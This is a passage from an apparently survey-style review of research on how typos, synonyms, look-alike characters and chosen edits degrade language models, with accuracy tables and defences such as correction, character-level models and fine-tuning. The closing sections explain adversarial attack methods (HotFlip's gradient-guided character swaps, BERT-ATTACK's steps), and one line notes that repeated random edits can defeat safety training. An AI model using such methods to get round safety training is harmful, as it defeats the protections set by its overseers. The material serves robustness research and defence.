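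GPT-5 also scored the quality of Opus's reasoning out of 100, and gave about two points less when the question contained edits. Better reasoning tended to come with correct answers. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the edit hasn't damaged it. However, GPT-5 could see the correct answer while scoring, which may have lowered its scores for reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

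### Edits that end up in the output

When a model writes code, it can copy errors from the edited prompt into its answer. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. One model wrote "numbe r" instead of the variable name "number", and a program with a space inside a name won't run. These failures are weak evidence of whether the models understood the problem. HumanEval's prompts also contain code for the model to continue, so an edit to the prompt can break the program before the model writes anything.

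On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama lost 3.2 points under the same group of edits and Qwen lost 14.9. Padding lowered Llama's score by 4.5 points and Qwen's by 44.6. Augmentation raised Llama's score by 11.8 points and lowered Qwen's by 11.3. These results would be hard to predict from the multiple-choice results, where no kind of padding lowered Qwen's score by more than 7.8 points on average.

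### How losses grow with the number of typos

Kodavali and Singh tested three spelling edits at three rates. Averaged over their 12 models, the losses on MMLU were as follows, in points:

| Edit | 10% of words | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| One letter removed | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| One letter doubled | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Doubling a letter reduced accuracy the least, presumably because the word keeps all its original letters in order. When one word in ten had a typo, a rate that would still count as careless typing, no model lost more than 2.8 points of accuracy.

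Their other benchmarks are weaker tests of robustness. On GPQA, most of the models scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, Gemma 2 2B's score rose from 7.4% to 22.2% when one word in ten had a typo. Kodavali and Singh describe this model as resilient. But its score on the original questions was below the 10% or so expected from guessing, so something probably went wrong in that test.

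When Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in succession to MMLU questions, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by about 45%, far more than either edit alone. The order of the edits also affected the result.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that typos deserve attention in legal tests because people without a lawyer have to write their own questions. They put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of 100 law exam questions and gave them to three small OpenAI models. Accuracy generally fell, but the drop varied by model, and more typos didn't always lower accuracy further. GPT-4.1 nano began several answers with "Likely a typo...". With only 100 questions, each answer changes accuracy by one percentage point, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

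Lou and Shin also cite PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark, for losses of roughly 20% to 33% from typos and grammatical errors. That study tested older models with adversarial prompts, so its figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy today's models lose to random typos.

### When a synonym changes the answer

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B mark students' short science answers against a reference answer and a marking scheme. They then edited the students' answers and compared the new marks with the correct ones. Synonym swaps reduced the model's accuracy most. Typos, scanning errors and inserted words reduced it less, and paraphrases made almost no difference.

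This seems to conflict with *Brittlebench*, where paraphrases with new words lowered Opus's score by only 0.1 points. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the conflict. A multiple-choice question usually contains several clues, and the options show what sort of answer to expect. A student's answer may be one short sentence whose mark depends on a single term. Changing "mass" to "weight" rarely matters in everyday writing, but it can make a correct physics answer wrong. A good grader should therefore react to differences in wording that a model judging film reviews can ignore.

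The quality of the swaps also matters. GPT-4o could choose words to suit the whole question, whereas Deng and colleagues used an automatic editing tool. They print two answers that the model marked correct before the swaps and incorrect afterwards. In one, "The motor will go on" became "The alarm will go off", which is a different claim, so the model was right to mark it incorrect. In the other, an explanation of why topaz is the hardest of several minerals became partly unreadable, with phrases such as "none others them same materials". The model then generated a statement that the student had named quartz, a word that appears in neither version.

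As with TextFooler's attacks on BERT, some of the measured loss comes from edits that changed the correct answer, and two examples aren't enough to estimate how much. So the study doesn't show that the model fails to understand synonyms.

### Do size and clean accuracy predict robustness?

Larger models seem to lose less accuracy than smaller ones within some families, but size doesn't reliably predict the loss across developers. In *Brittlebench*, Qwen3 models lost 9.3 points to typos at 4 billion parameters, 8.5 at 8 billion and 7.5 at 32 billion. Llama 3.1 lost 9.3 points at 8 billion and 7.1 at 70 billion. But GPT-5, a leading commercial model, lost as much as the smallest Qwen, while Opus lost less than any of the others. With quotation marks, the Qwen models lost 7.2, 16.5 and 4.6 points from smallest to largest, so larger models didn't always lose less even within that family.

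Kodavali and Singh conclude that model size and robustness have no clear link. With typos in half the words, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 lost 6.8 points on MMLU, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lost 5.5. But Llama had less accuracy to lose. Phi-4 kept 87% of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, while Llama kept 74%. By this measure the larger model was more robust, which agrees with the earlier finding by Tsuji and colleagues that larger models keep more of their accuracy as typos increase. However, Gemma 7B, half the size of Phi-4, kept 91%, more than either.

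High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness. Phi-3.5-mini had the second-highest score of the 12 models on the original MMLU questions but lost the most accuracy. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models saw few typos in training because their developers relied on synthetic and carefully filtered text. This explanation fits the idea that models learn common misspellings from their training data, but the study didn't test it.

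Ganesh and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on the original voice-assistant requests, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points to typos. Qwen2.5 7B started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3 points. This left them almost level on the misspelled requests, at 60.1% and 61.1%. The two models are about the same size and come from the same developer, so the difference probably comes from their training.

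These figures come from 500 requests and one random set of typos, so another set might change the ranking. The requests averaged about seven words, which leaves little context if a typo hits the important word. The DeepSeek model's loss of 25.9 points may also be partly due to the test's output limit. Ganesh and colleagues allowed only 20 tokens, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A smaller DeepSeek model scored zero on the original requests because it ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

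Two other edits in that study had almost no effect. Removing punctuation raised average accuracy by 0.24 points. Changing all letters to lower case did not change the accuracy of any of the 28 models that scored above 30% on the original requests, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case.

Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, most of them at several levels of precision. Quantization lowers precision, shrinking a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up as much memory as one with 2 billion at 16 bits. They made 15 kinds of character and word edits to trivia questions, including typos, emoji, slang and words translated into other languages.

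Accuracy on the edited questions rose with the total number of bits used to store the model, and for a given total, 4-bit models did best. Storing a model at 4 bits therefore doesn't seem to make it much worse at handling edited text. But these results give the accuracy after the edits, not the accuracy lost. A model that falls from 80% to 70% still beats one that falls from 60% to 55%, although it loses twice as many points. The heavier setting also used up to 16 edits per question, enough to change every word of a short one, so some edited questions may no longer have had the same answer.

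Ayadi and colleagues also found that, on edited questions, a model's uncertainty was less useful for identifying its wrong answers when the model was larger, even though larger models answered more of these questions correctly.

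## Why do misspellings cost more than filler words, and what repairs them?

A misspelling damages a word that the model may need, while a filler such as "um" leaves the other words intact. When researchers misspelled one word in ten, four open models lost between 7 and 24 points of accuracy on average, depending on the benchmark and the kind of error. Fillers lowered accuracy by less than one point. Correcting the spelling first protected BERT well. With large language models, correcting the prompt has mostly failed, but further training on noisy text has helped.

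### One word in ten

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested three edits: replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swapping two adjacent letters, and inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know". Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B each answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (choosing which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work), HellaSwag (choosing which of four continuations fits a text) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models, in percent.

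| Benchmark | Unedited | Wrong keys | Letter swaps | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| PIQA | 79.7 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | 68.6 | 55.7 | 44.4 | 68.2 |

Qwen was the most accurate of the four models on GSM8K, but its score fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with letter swaps. With filler words, it scored 84.0%.

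Which task is most vulnerable depends on the measure. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is mathematics, but guessing gets about 50% on PIQA and almost nothing on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Wrong-key typos removed 55% of the accuracy above guessing on PIQA and 19% on GSM8K. When 30% of the words contained a wrong-key typo, PIQA accuracy was 49%, no better than chance.

These losses are much larger than those in Kodavali and Singh's tests, where typos in 10% of words lowered the scores of 12 open models on exam questions by an average of 1.6 points. The two studies used different benchmarks and different code for making typos, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap.

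### Fragments and attention

Zhu and colleagues propose that the unfamiliar tokens of a fragmented word receive a large share of the model's attention. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so this leaves less attention for the rest of the question. They call this attention diversion and measure it as the share of attention that goes to altered tokens. When 10% of the words contained wrong-key typos, the share was 7.7% in Llama and 24.1% in Qwen. With filler words, it stayed below 2.5%.

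However, the size of this share doesn't predict how far accuracy falls. In Llama, the fragments received less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but accuracy fell further on GSM8K.

Typos also make a text longer in tokens, and the extra length could itself hurt performance. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama the same 500 GSM8K problems in five versions, one padded with neutral words to match the length of the misspelled text. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens divided by the original number.

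| Version | Tokens | Fragmentation (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59 | 0 | 69.4 |
| Fillers | 63 | 1.0 | 68.6 |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 1.0 | 66.2 |
| Wrong keys | 62 | 8.0 | 64.2 |
| Letter swaps | 62 | 7.9 | 68.2 |

Wrong keys did 2 points more damage than padding of the same length, a difference of ten problems. Letter swaps did less damage than the padding, although they caused as much fragmentation as wrong keys. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the letter-swap result doesn't fit. It also conflicts with their main test, where letter swaps at the same rate lowered the same model's GSM8K score by 27.8 points instead of 1.2. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large with 500 problems, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

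A larger analysis supports the explanation better. Zhu and colleagues examined what predicted errors after typos were added, using 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the unedited question correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of an error, and the effect was stronger after adjusting for the number of added tokens. But the analysis combined texts with typos in 5% to 30% of their words, so fragmentation partly reflects how many words were misspelled, and more misspelled words would do more harm under almost any explanation.

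Splitting words without misspelling them can be fairly harmless. *Broken Tokens?* found that splitting Chinese text into single characters lowered Qwen2.5 7B's scores by only 3.6 points on exam questions and 2.0 on mathematics. Tao and colleagues also found that the number of changed tokens doesn't fully explain an edit's effect. When a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far.

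A test of the larger Llama 3.3 70B on 100 GSM8K problems supports the same conclusion. Putting errors typical of scanned text in 20% of the words caused 15.4% fragmentation but lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Swapping letters in 10% of the words caused 4.8% fragmentation and lowered accuracy to 79%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce pieces more familiar to the model. Alternatively, the letter swaps may have changed the numbers in the problems.

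### Typos that change a number

Swapping characters can turn 48 into 84, which changes the problem's correct answer, so a model that solves the new problem is marked wrong. In 237 cases where a model had solved the original GSM8K problem, swaps led to an error 77% of the time if they altered a number and 33% of the time if they didn't.

Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that damage depends on whether the rest of the text can make up for the lost word. That is reasonable for a misspelled verb or name, but even a human reader couldn't recover a changed number. Some of the 24-point loss on GSM8K therefore probably doesn't reflect a weakness in the models, although the 33% figure shows that swaps also cause errors without changing a number. Jain and colleagues mostly avoided changing numbers by putting typos only in tokens that contain a letter.

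In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence added and swapped letters either in the part needed for the answer or in an irrelevant passage of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second, although the fragments drew attention in both. Diverting attention therefore seems to do little harm on its own, and the damage seems to depend mostly on which words the typos hit.

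### Restoring attention, words or both

To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues ran each model on an unedited problem and on a copy with letter swaps. They then transferred parts of the first run into the second. In one condition they transferred the attention scores, in another the vectors of the correctly spelled words, and in a third both. They report the share of the lost accuracy that each transfer recovered:

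recovery = (A_restored − A_misspelled) / (A_unedited − A_misspelled),

where A is accuracy. Each model had 100 GSM8K problems, so the results convert easily into numbers of problems. A minus sign means that the transfer made the model solve fewer.

| Model | Lost to letter swaps | Attention restored | Words restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
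| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

For Llama, restoring both attention and word content recovered 24 of the 34 lost problems, or 71%. If the two effects were independent, the expected gain would have been 19 − 14 = 5 problems. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and word content are coupled. Directing attention to the right positions does not help if the tokens there are wrong, and it can make the model perform worse than it would with no intervention.

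Restoring both gives the model nearly all the information from the unedited run, so it should solve nearly as many problems as it did in that run. But restoring both recovered only 45% to 71% of the loss in three models and did further damage in Qwen. The transfer itself must therefore do some harm, perhaps because it has to copy one correct word into several token positions. Qwen may also respond differently because it combines attention layers with layers of another type. Zhu and colleagues point out that Qwen had lost only 14 problems, which makes its percentages very uncertain.

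The samples are small for the other models too. When both the words and attention are restored, the 95% confidence interval for Mistral's recovery is 17% to 94%. Restoring the words alone had a statistically clear benefit only in Llama. The safest conclusion is that restoring attention alone doesn't help.

Reducing attention to the fragments doesn't help either. When Zhu and colleagues weakened attention to unusual tokens in Llama, accuracy on GSM8K fell by as much as 31 points. This fits the earlier evidence that models rebuild words from their fragments in the early layers, which requires attending to those fragments.

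### GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning

Zhu and colleagues found that typos reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, wrong-key typos in 10% of the words lowered its average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%, a loss of 9.3 points. With reasoning set to high, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, a loss of 14.7 points. Letter swaps lowered accuracy by 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 points with it.

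They suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps, but they couldn't test this without access to the model's internals. The results also come from only 100 questions per benchmark and varied a good deal between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, wrong keys lowered the score by 23 points with reasoning and 6 without, but on PIQA they lowered it by 8 with reasoning and 16 without. Over all 400 questions, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between the scores with and without reasoning on misspelled text about one time in twenty.

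In *Brittlebench*, chain-of-thought prompting reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss of accuracy by 0.4 points. For GPT-4o, wrong keys lowered accuracy by an average of 5.3 points with or without step-by-step reasoning, while letter swaps lowered it by 5.3 points with reasoning and 2.8 without. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's GSM8K score rose from 42% to 50% after the typos, which shows how much scores on a sample of 100 can vary. Reasoning often raises accuracy on misspelled questions, but it hasn't reliably reduced the loss that misspellings cause.

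### Correcting the text before BERT gets it

Most of the detailed work on repairs concerns BERT and attackers who search for the most harmful typo. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted one-letter edit of a film review until one changed the classifier's answer. They never changed the first or last letter of a word, and people judged that 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their sentiment. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. "Any edit" also allows deleted letters and wrong-key typos.

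| Defence | Unedited | One swap | One added letter | Any edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Training on random typos | 90.2 | 68.3 | 43.6 | 41.0 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| Spelling checker | 89.0 | 84.5 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Word recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 85.5 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Word recogniser with larger backup | 89.3 | 89.1 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
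| Word recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 88.3 | 78.0 | 75.0 |

Without a defence, BERT did worse under the same attack than an older network, an LSTM that took in whole words. The LSTM fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, so it started 11 points below BERT and finished 13 points above it. The attacker has more to try against BERT because each misspelling gives it different tokens, whereas the LSTM gets the same "unknown" symbol each time. An LSTM that took in single letters had the same weakness as BERT and fell from 70.3% to 32.6%.

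Adversarial training finds edits that fool the model, adds them to its training data, and repeats the process with new edits. It barely helped because BERT learned to handle the misspellings it had seen but not misspellings of other words.

The word recogniser is a separate, small LSTM that predicts the intended words before BERT processes the text. For each word, it takes in the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears between them. It uses these and the surrounding words to choose from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Because it ignores the order of the inner letters, swapping them can't change its output, so the last row of the table has 88.3% both before and after a swap.

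Words outside the vocabulary need separate treatment. The recogniser can leave them unchanged, pass them to a backup recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace them with a neutral word such as "a". The backup made the fewest errors, getting 6.9% of words wrong compared with 10.6% for the neutral word, but the neutral word gave better protection when the attacker could use any edit. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

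sensitivity = E_s[number of distinct outputs / number of edited versions].

The average is over sentences s, and outputs count as distinct if the classifier would treat them differently. If 100 edited versions of a sentence produce only 11 distinct outputs, the attacker has 11 real options instead of 100. Sensitivity was 11.3% with the neutral word, 14.7% with the backup and 30.3% when unknown words went through unchanged.

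### What correction costs on clean text

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy by 2 points on unedited film reviews. On a task where BERT had to decide whether two sentences meant the same, it lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not lower accuracy on unedited sentences in that task. After a one-letter attack, accuracy was 84.5% with this method, compared with 60.0% for BERT without a defence. This part of the test had only 200 examples.

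*FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives examples of such errors from a news sentence about the quiz show host Alex Trebek. A word recogniser replaced his first and last names with "unknown". Robust Encodings, a method that groups similar spellings and replaces each group with one word, changed "host" to "heart" and "minor" to "mother".

Nguyen and Chen's own method considers only words within one edit of the original and uses the neighbouring words to choose between them. Its vocabulary has 100,000 words, so it discards fewer names. Across six language tasks, BERT was generally more accurate with this method than with the alternatives, on both clean and misspelled text. But some typos can't be detected from the text. If "Tom" becomes "Tim" in one of two sentences, the sentences may no longer contradict each other, and "Tim" is still a correctly spelled name.

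### Letters and bytes instead of subword tokens

Another approach is to change how the model takes in text, so that a typo can't break a word into unfamiliar pieces. In *CharacterBERT*, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) kept BERT's Transformer layers but replaced its tokenizer with a convolutional network that builds a single vector for each word from its letters. They tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, using pairs of sentences from clinical notes. On clean text, it scored less than a point above a BERT model trained the same way. With 40% of the words misspelled, it led by about 5 points.

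CharacterBERT's main drawback is slower training. Pre-training took 55 hours, compared with 26.5 for BERT, and fine-tuning took 19% longer on average. Once trained, CharacterBERT was slightly faster than BERT, and it had no general disadvantage on clean text.

*MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) avoids repeating the pre-training. It trains an LSTM to read text as letters, misspellings included, and produce the vectors that BERT's own tokenizer and word table would give for the correct text. The LSTM replaces those two parts, and the rest of BERT stays as it was. Jezabek and Singh tested it with an attack that misspells up to ten words strongly associated with a label, with at most four attempts per word. The table shows accuracy on 500 reviews from each dataset.

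| System | Long reviews, unedited | Letter edits | Letter and space edits | Short reviews, unedited | Letter edits | Letter and space edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 91.4 | 42.2 | 38.8 |
| Robust Encodings | 78.6 | 72.0 | 53.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 | 33.8 |
| MockingBERT | 86.8 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 86.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

Robust Encodings gave the best protection against letter edits, but it lowered accuracy on clean text by 9 to 16 points and failed when the attack also split and joined words. MockingBERT lowered accuracy on clean text by 1 to 5 points and worked against both kinds of edit. Training BERT itself on misspelled long reviews lowered its accuracy under letter and space edits from 58.6% to 55.4%.

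A byte-level model treats each byte as a token, so an English typo usually changes only one or two tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design and sources of text but different tokenizers. On English spelling and grammar errors, the byte-level model lost 4% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 11%. On a mixture of typos, scanning errors and spacing errors, it lost 14%, close to the average of 15%. The best model on that mixture, which used the TokenMonster tokenizer, lost 10%. TokenMonster uses whole words and pieces but limits the number of ways it can split the same word. This model was less accurate on unedited text.

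A byte-level model also sees less text for the same training budget. With 100 billion tokens, the byte-level model covered about 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer covered 471. Increasing model size helped only a little. Models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters both lost 26% of their accuracy on average, and one with 7 billion lost 22%. The general part of this benchmark has only 40 basic questions, each in many versions, so small differences between tokenizers may not generalize.

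Tao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for CANINE, a letter-based model. After the same fine-tuning on sentence pairs, CANINE kept 70% of its score for rating sentence similarity when they replaced 10% of characters at random, while three subword models kept 53% on average. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps subword tokens but adds information about each token's spelling to its vector. A misspelled word would still split into several tokens, but the method requires almost no extra computation.

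### Look-alike and phonetic spellings

People trying to get past a filter can replace letters with similar-looking symbols or spell words by sound. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested both on RoBERTa, altering randomly chosen words in three tasks: labelling parts of speech, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting toxic comments.

Look-alike letters were among the most damaging of the ten edits Eger and Benz tested. With only 20% of the words selected, RoBERTa lost more than 40% of its score on the sentence-pair task, and at higher rates it did worse than guessing. Eger and Benz put this down partly to symbols missing from the vocabulary of RoBERTa's tokenizer. Phonetic spellings did the least damage, lowering the score by at most 10% even with 80% of the words selected. But the program that generated them often returned the original word, so fewer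 than 80% of the words actually changed.

Training RoBERTa on the same kind of edit it was tested on raised its scores by an average of 12 to 20 points, depending on the task. But a defender may not know which kind of edit to expect, and training on every kind except the one tested raised scores by only 4 to 10 points.

Correctors built for ordinary typos are badly suited to these spellings. One of Eger and Benz's phonetic examples, "Advorcariel", differs from "Adversarial" by three letters, while Nguyen and Chen's method considers only words one edit away. A word with several look-alike letters can be even further from its original. If a phonetic error is a real word, such as "bite" for "byte", a dictionary can't detect it. Eger and Benz didn't test a corrector, so they can't say how often correction fails. Belinkov and Bisk's earlier results give some idea, since Google's spell-checker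 recovered only a small part of the translation quality lost to real French misspellings.

Some look-alikes are simpler to repair. Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, includes many decorative versions of ordinary letters, which software can convert back before tokenization. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, the 14 models lost an average of 53% of their accuracy on text styled this way. The byte-level model lost just as much, but the model whose tokenizer makes this conversion lost only 11%. However, the conversion prevents that model from writing the decorative characters. The standard conversion also doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", which looks the same as the Latin letter.

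Correction can also remove something the writer intended. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) gives examples such as dialect spellings and stretched words like "wooow", which express emphasis. "Labour" and "labor" are also both correct, so a corrector that accepts only one changes text that had no error.

### Repairing prompts for large language models

For large language models, the simplest repair is to correct the prompt or ask a model to correct it. Zhu and colleagues tried four versions of this repair with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions per test. The table shows how many more questions the model answered correctly with each repair than without it. For the tests in the first three rows, typos had reduced the number of correct answers by 10 to 16.

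| Repair | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, letter swaps | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning that the prompt may contain typos | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| The model corrects the prompt itself | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B corrects the prompt | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes from the spelling checker are small enough to be due to chance. Self-correction failed badly on BoolQ because the model rewrote parts of the passage it needed to answer the question. The larger Llama avoided this, but its corrections helped in only one of the four tests.

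Zhu and colleagues also built a program that looks for misspelled words by their rarity, their fragmentation and how unexpected they are in context. It found most of the damaged words but restored the right one only 67% to 70% of the time, and it altered 22% to 25% of the words it should have left alone. In eight tests on four models, it never produced a statistically clear improvement. A wrong correction can do more harm than a typo because a fluent but wrong word gives no sign of an error. No program of this kind can restore a changed number.

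Korean raises similar difficulties. Its letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks, and a wrong letter often produces another valid block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little or no reliable gain from an automatic corrector or from a warning about typos. Chain-of-thought prompting did better. It raised the accuracy of one model, A.X-Light, by more than 5.9 points on every kind of typo. But it also raised accuracy on clean text by 7.6 points, from 49.5% to 57.1%, so the model may have become better at answering the questions rather than at handling typos.

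Further training looks more promising. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B to classify news on training data that included noisy text. Accuracy rose by 13% at a noise rate of 30%, and went from 67% to 68% on clean text. They also trained about 0.5% of the parameters of Qwen2.5 7B to judge film reviews, which improved accuracy by 5% at a noise rate of 10% and by 19% at a rate of 30%, with no loss on clean text. These gains were against random noise, whereas Pruthi and colleagues found that training on random typos barely helped BERT against an attacker who searched for the most damaging typo.

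## What happens when edits are chosen by search or inserted text misleads?

A model can answer correctly after almost every random edit and still fail against an attacker, who needs only one edit that works. Pre-trained models also help attackers find replacement words that fit the sentence. Inserted text can cause wrong answers without any search. Recent language models ignore most irrelevant text, but a sentence that resembles the answer still misleads many of them.

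### Average loss and worst-case loss

Pruthi and colleagues' robustness formula can be rewritten in terms of loss, with A(s) again standing for the permitted edits of a text s. Write ℓ(s′, y) for the model's loss on an edited text s′ with correct label y, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

average loss = E_s [ mean over s′ in A(s) of ℓ(s′, y) ]

worst-case loss = E_s [ max over s′ in A(s) of ℓ(s′, y) ].

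The worst-case loss can be large even when the average loss is small. If a text has N equally likely edits, the largest loss can be up to N times the mean. A 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has 11^20 versions, or about 7 × 10^20, so some edits can be harmful even if the average loss is tiny.

Suppose 2% of the candidate edits cause an error and an attacker may try 100 of them. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

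1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87.

The result changes if harmful edits are more common for some texts than for others:

| Where the harmful edits are | Errors with one random edit | Errors after 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the edits of every text | 2% | 87% |
| 4% of the edits of half the texts, none for the rest | 2% | 49% |
| All edits of 2% of the texts, none for the rest | 2% | 2% |

Real models fall between these extremes. In the typo tests by Chen, Gao and colleagues, RoBERTa misclassified about a tenth of the misspelled versions of reviews. If these errors had been independent, it would have classified all 100 versions correctly for almost no review. It did so for more than a third of them, so the errors were concentrated in certain reviews.

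Repeated random edits can also defeat a model's safety training.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't have to test every edit. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a network that takes in each letter as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the actual letter is 1 and the others are 0. Replacing letter a with letter b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss J is

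change ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the two entries at that position. Suppose the derivatives at the last letter of "mood" are −0.2 for "d", 0.1 for "n" and 0.9 for "P". The estimated increase in loss is 0.3 for "moon" and 1.1 for "mooP", so the attack would choose "mooP". The numbers are invented, but the edit is real. It changed the network's classification of a news item about Soweto from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

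Running the network once and computing its gradients once is enough to estimate how much every possible character swap would change the loss. Testing each swap separately in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs. The estimates can be wrong because they are calculated as if the loss changed at a constant rate from one character to the other.

Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for several edits that work well together by keeping the ten most promising combinations at each step. The attack made the network assign a wrong label with at least 90% confidence to more than 90% of news items. Human accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on the altered items.

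In a test with the full set of news items, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time against the original network. Training on edits found by trying random letters lowered the rate only to 95.6%, while training on gradient-chosen edits lowered it to 69.3%.

Gradients also find harmful swaps in pre-trained models. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models on 300 passages. They picked token positions at random and used gradients to shortlist 50 replacements for each. They then tried each replacement and kept the one that raised the loss most. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each next token, so a higher loss means worse prediction. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions.

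| Model | 5% of tokens, random | 5%, gradient | 30%, random | 30%, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

GPT-2's loss on the unedited passages was 3.92. Changing up to 5% of the tokens raised it by 0.89 with random replacements and by 1.46 with gradient-guided ones. The gradient-guided replacements raised loss more in all six models, at both the 5% and 30% rates. Most of the advantage seems to have come from testing the shortlisted replacements. When Chan and colleagues used only the replacement with the highest gradient estimate, GPT-2's loss at the 30% rate was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens.

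Much of the damage in earlier attacks came from editing important words, but this attack chose positions at random and so couldn't concentrate on them. On the other hand, its replacements didn't have to preserve meaning, and the loss probably includes the model's difficulty in predicting the strange new tokens. The study shows that random swaps understate the possible damage, but it doesn't show how many more wrong answers a guided attack would cause.

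### Using BERT to attack BERT

BERT's training on missing words makes it good at suggesting words that fit a context, and an attacker can use these suggestions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, proceed as follows:

1. Replace each word in turn with BERT's blank marker, and rank the words by how far the target model's score for the correct label falls.
2. Run the original text through a separate copy of BERT and list its most likely words at each position.
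3. Remove very common words from the list and, for sentiment tasks, known antonyms.
4. Work down the ranking and try the remaining candidates, much as TextFooler does, until the label changes.

The method leaves the original word visible in the second step, so BERT's suggestions tend to stay closer to the original meaning. If a blank replaced "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

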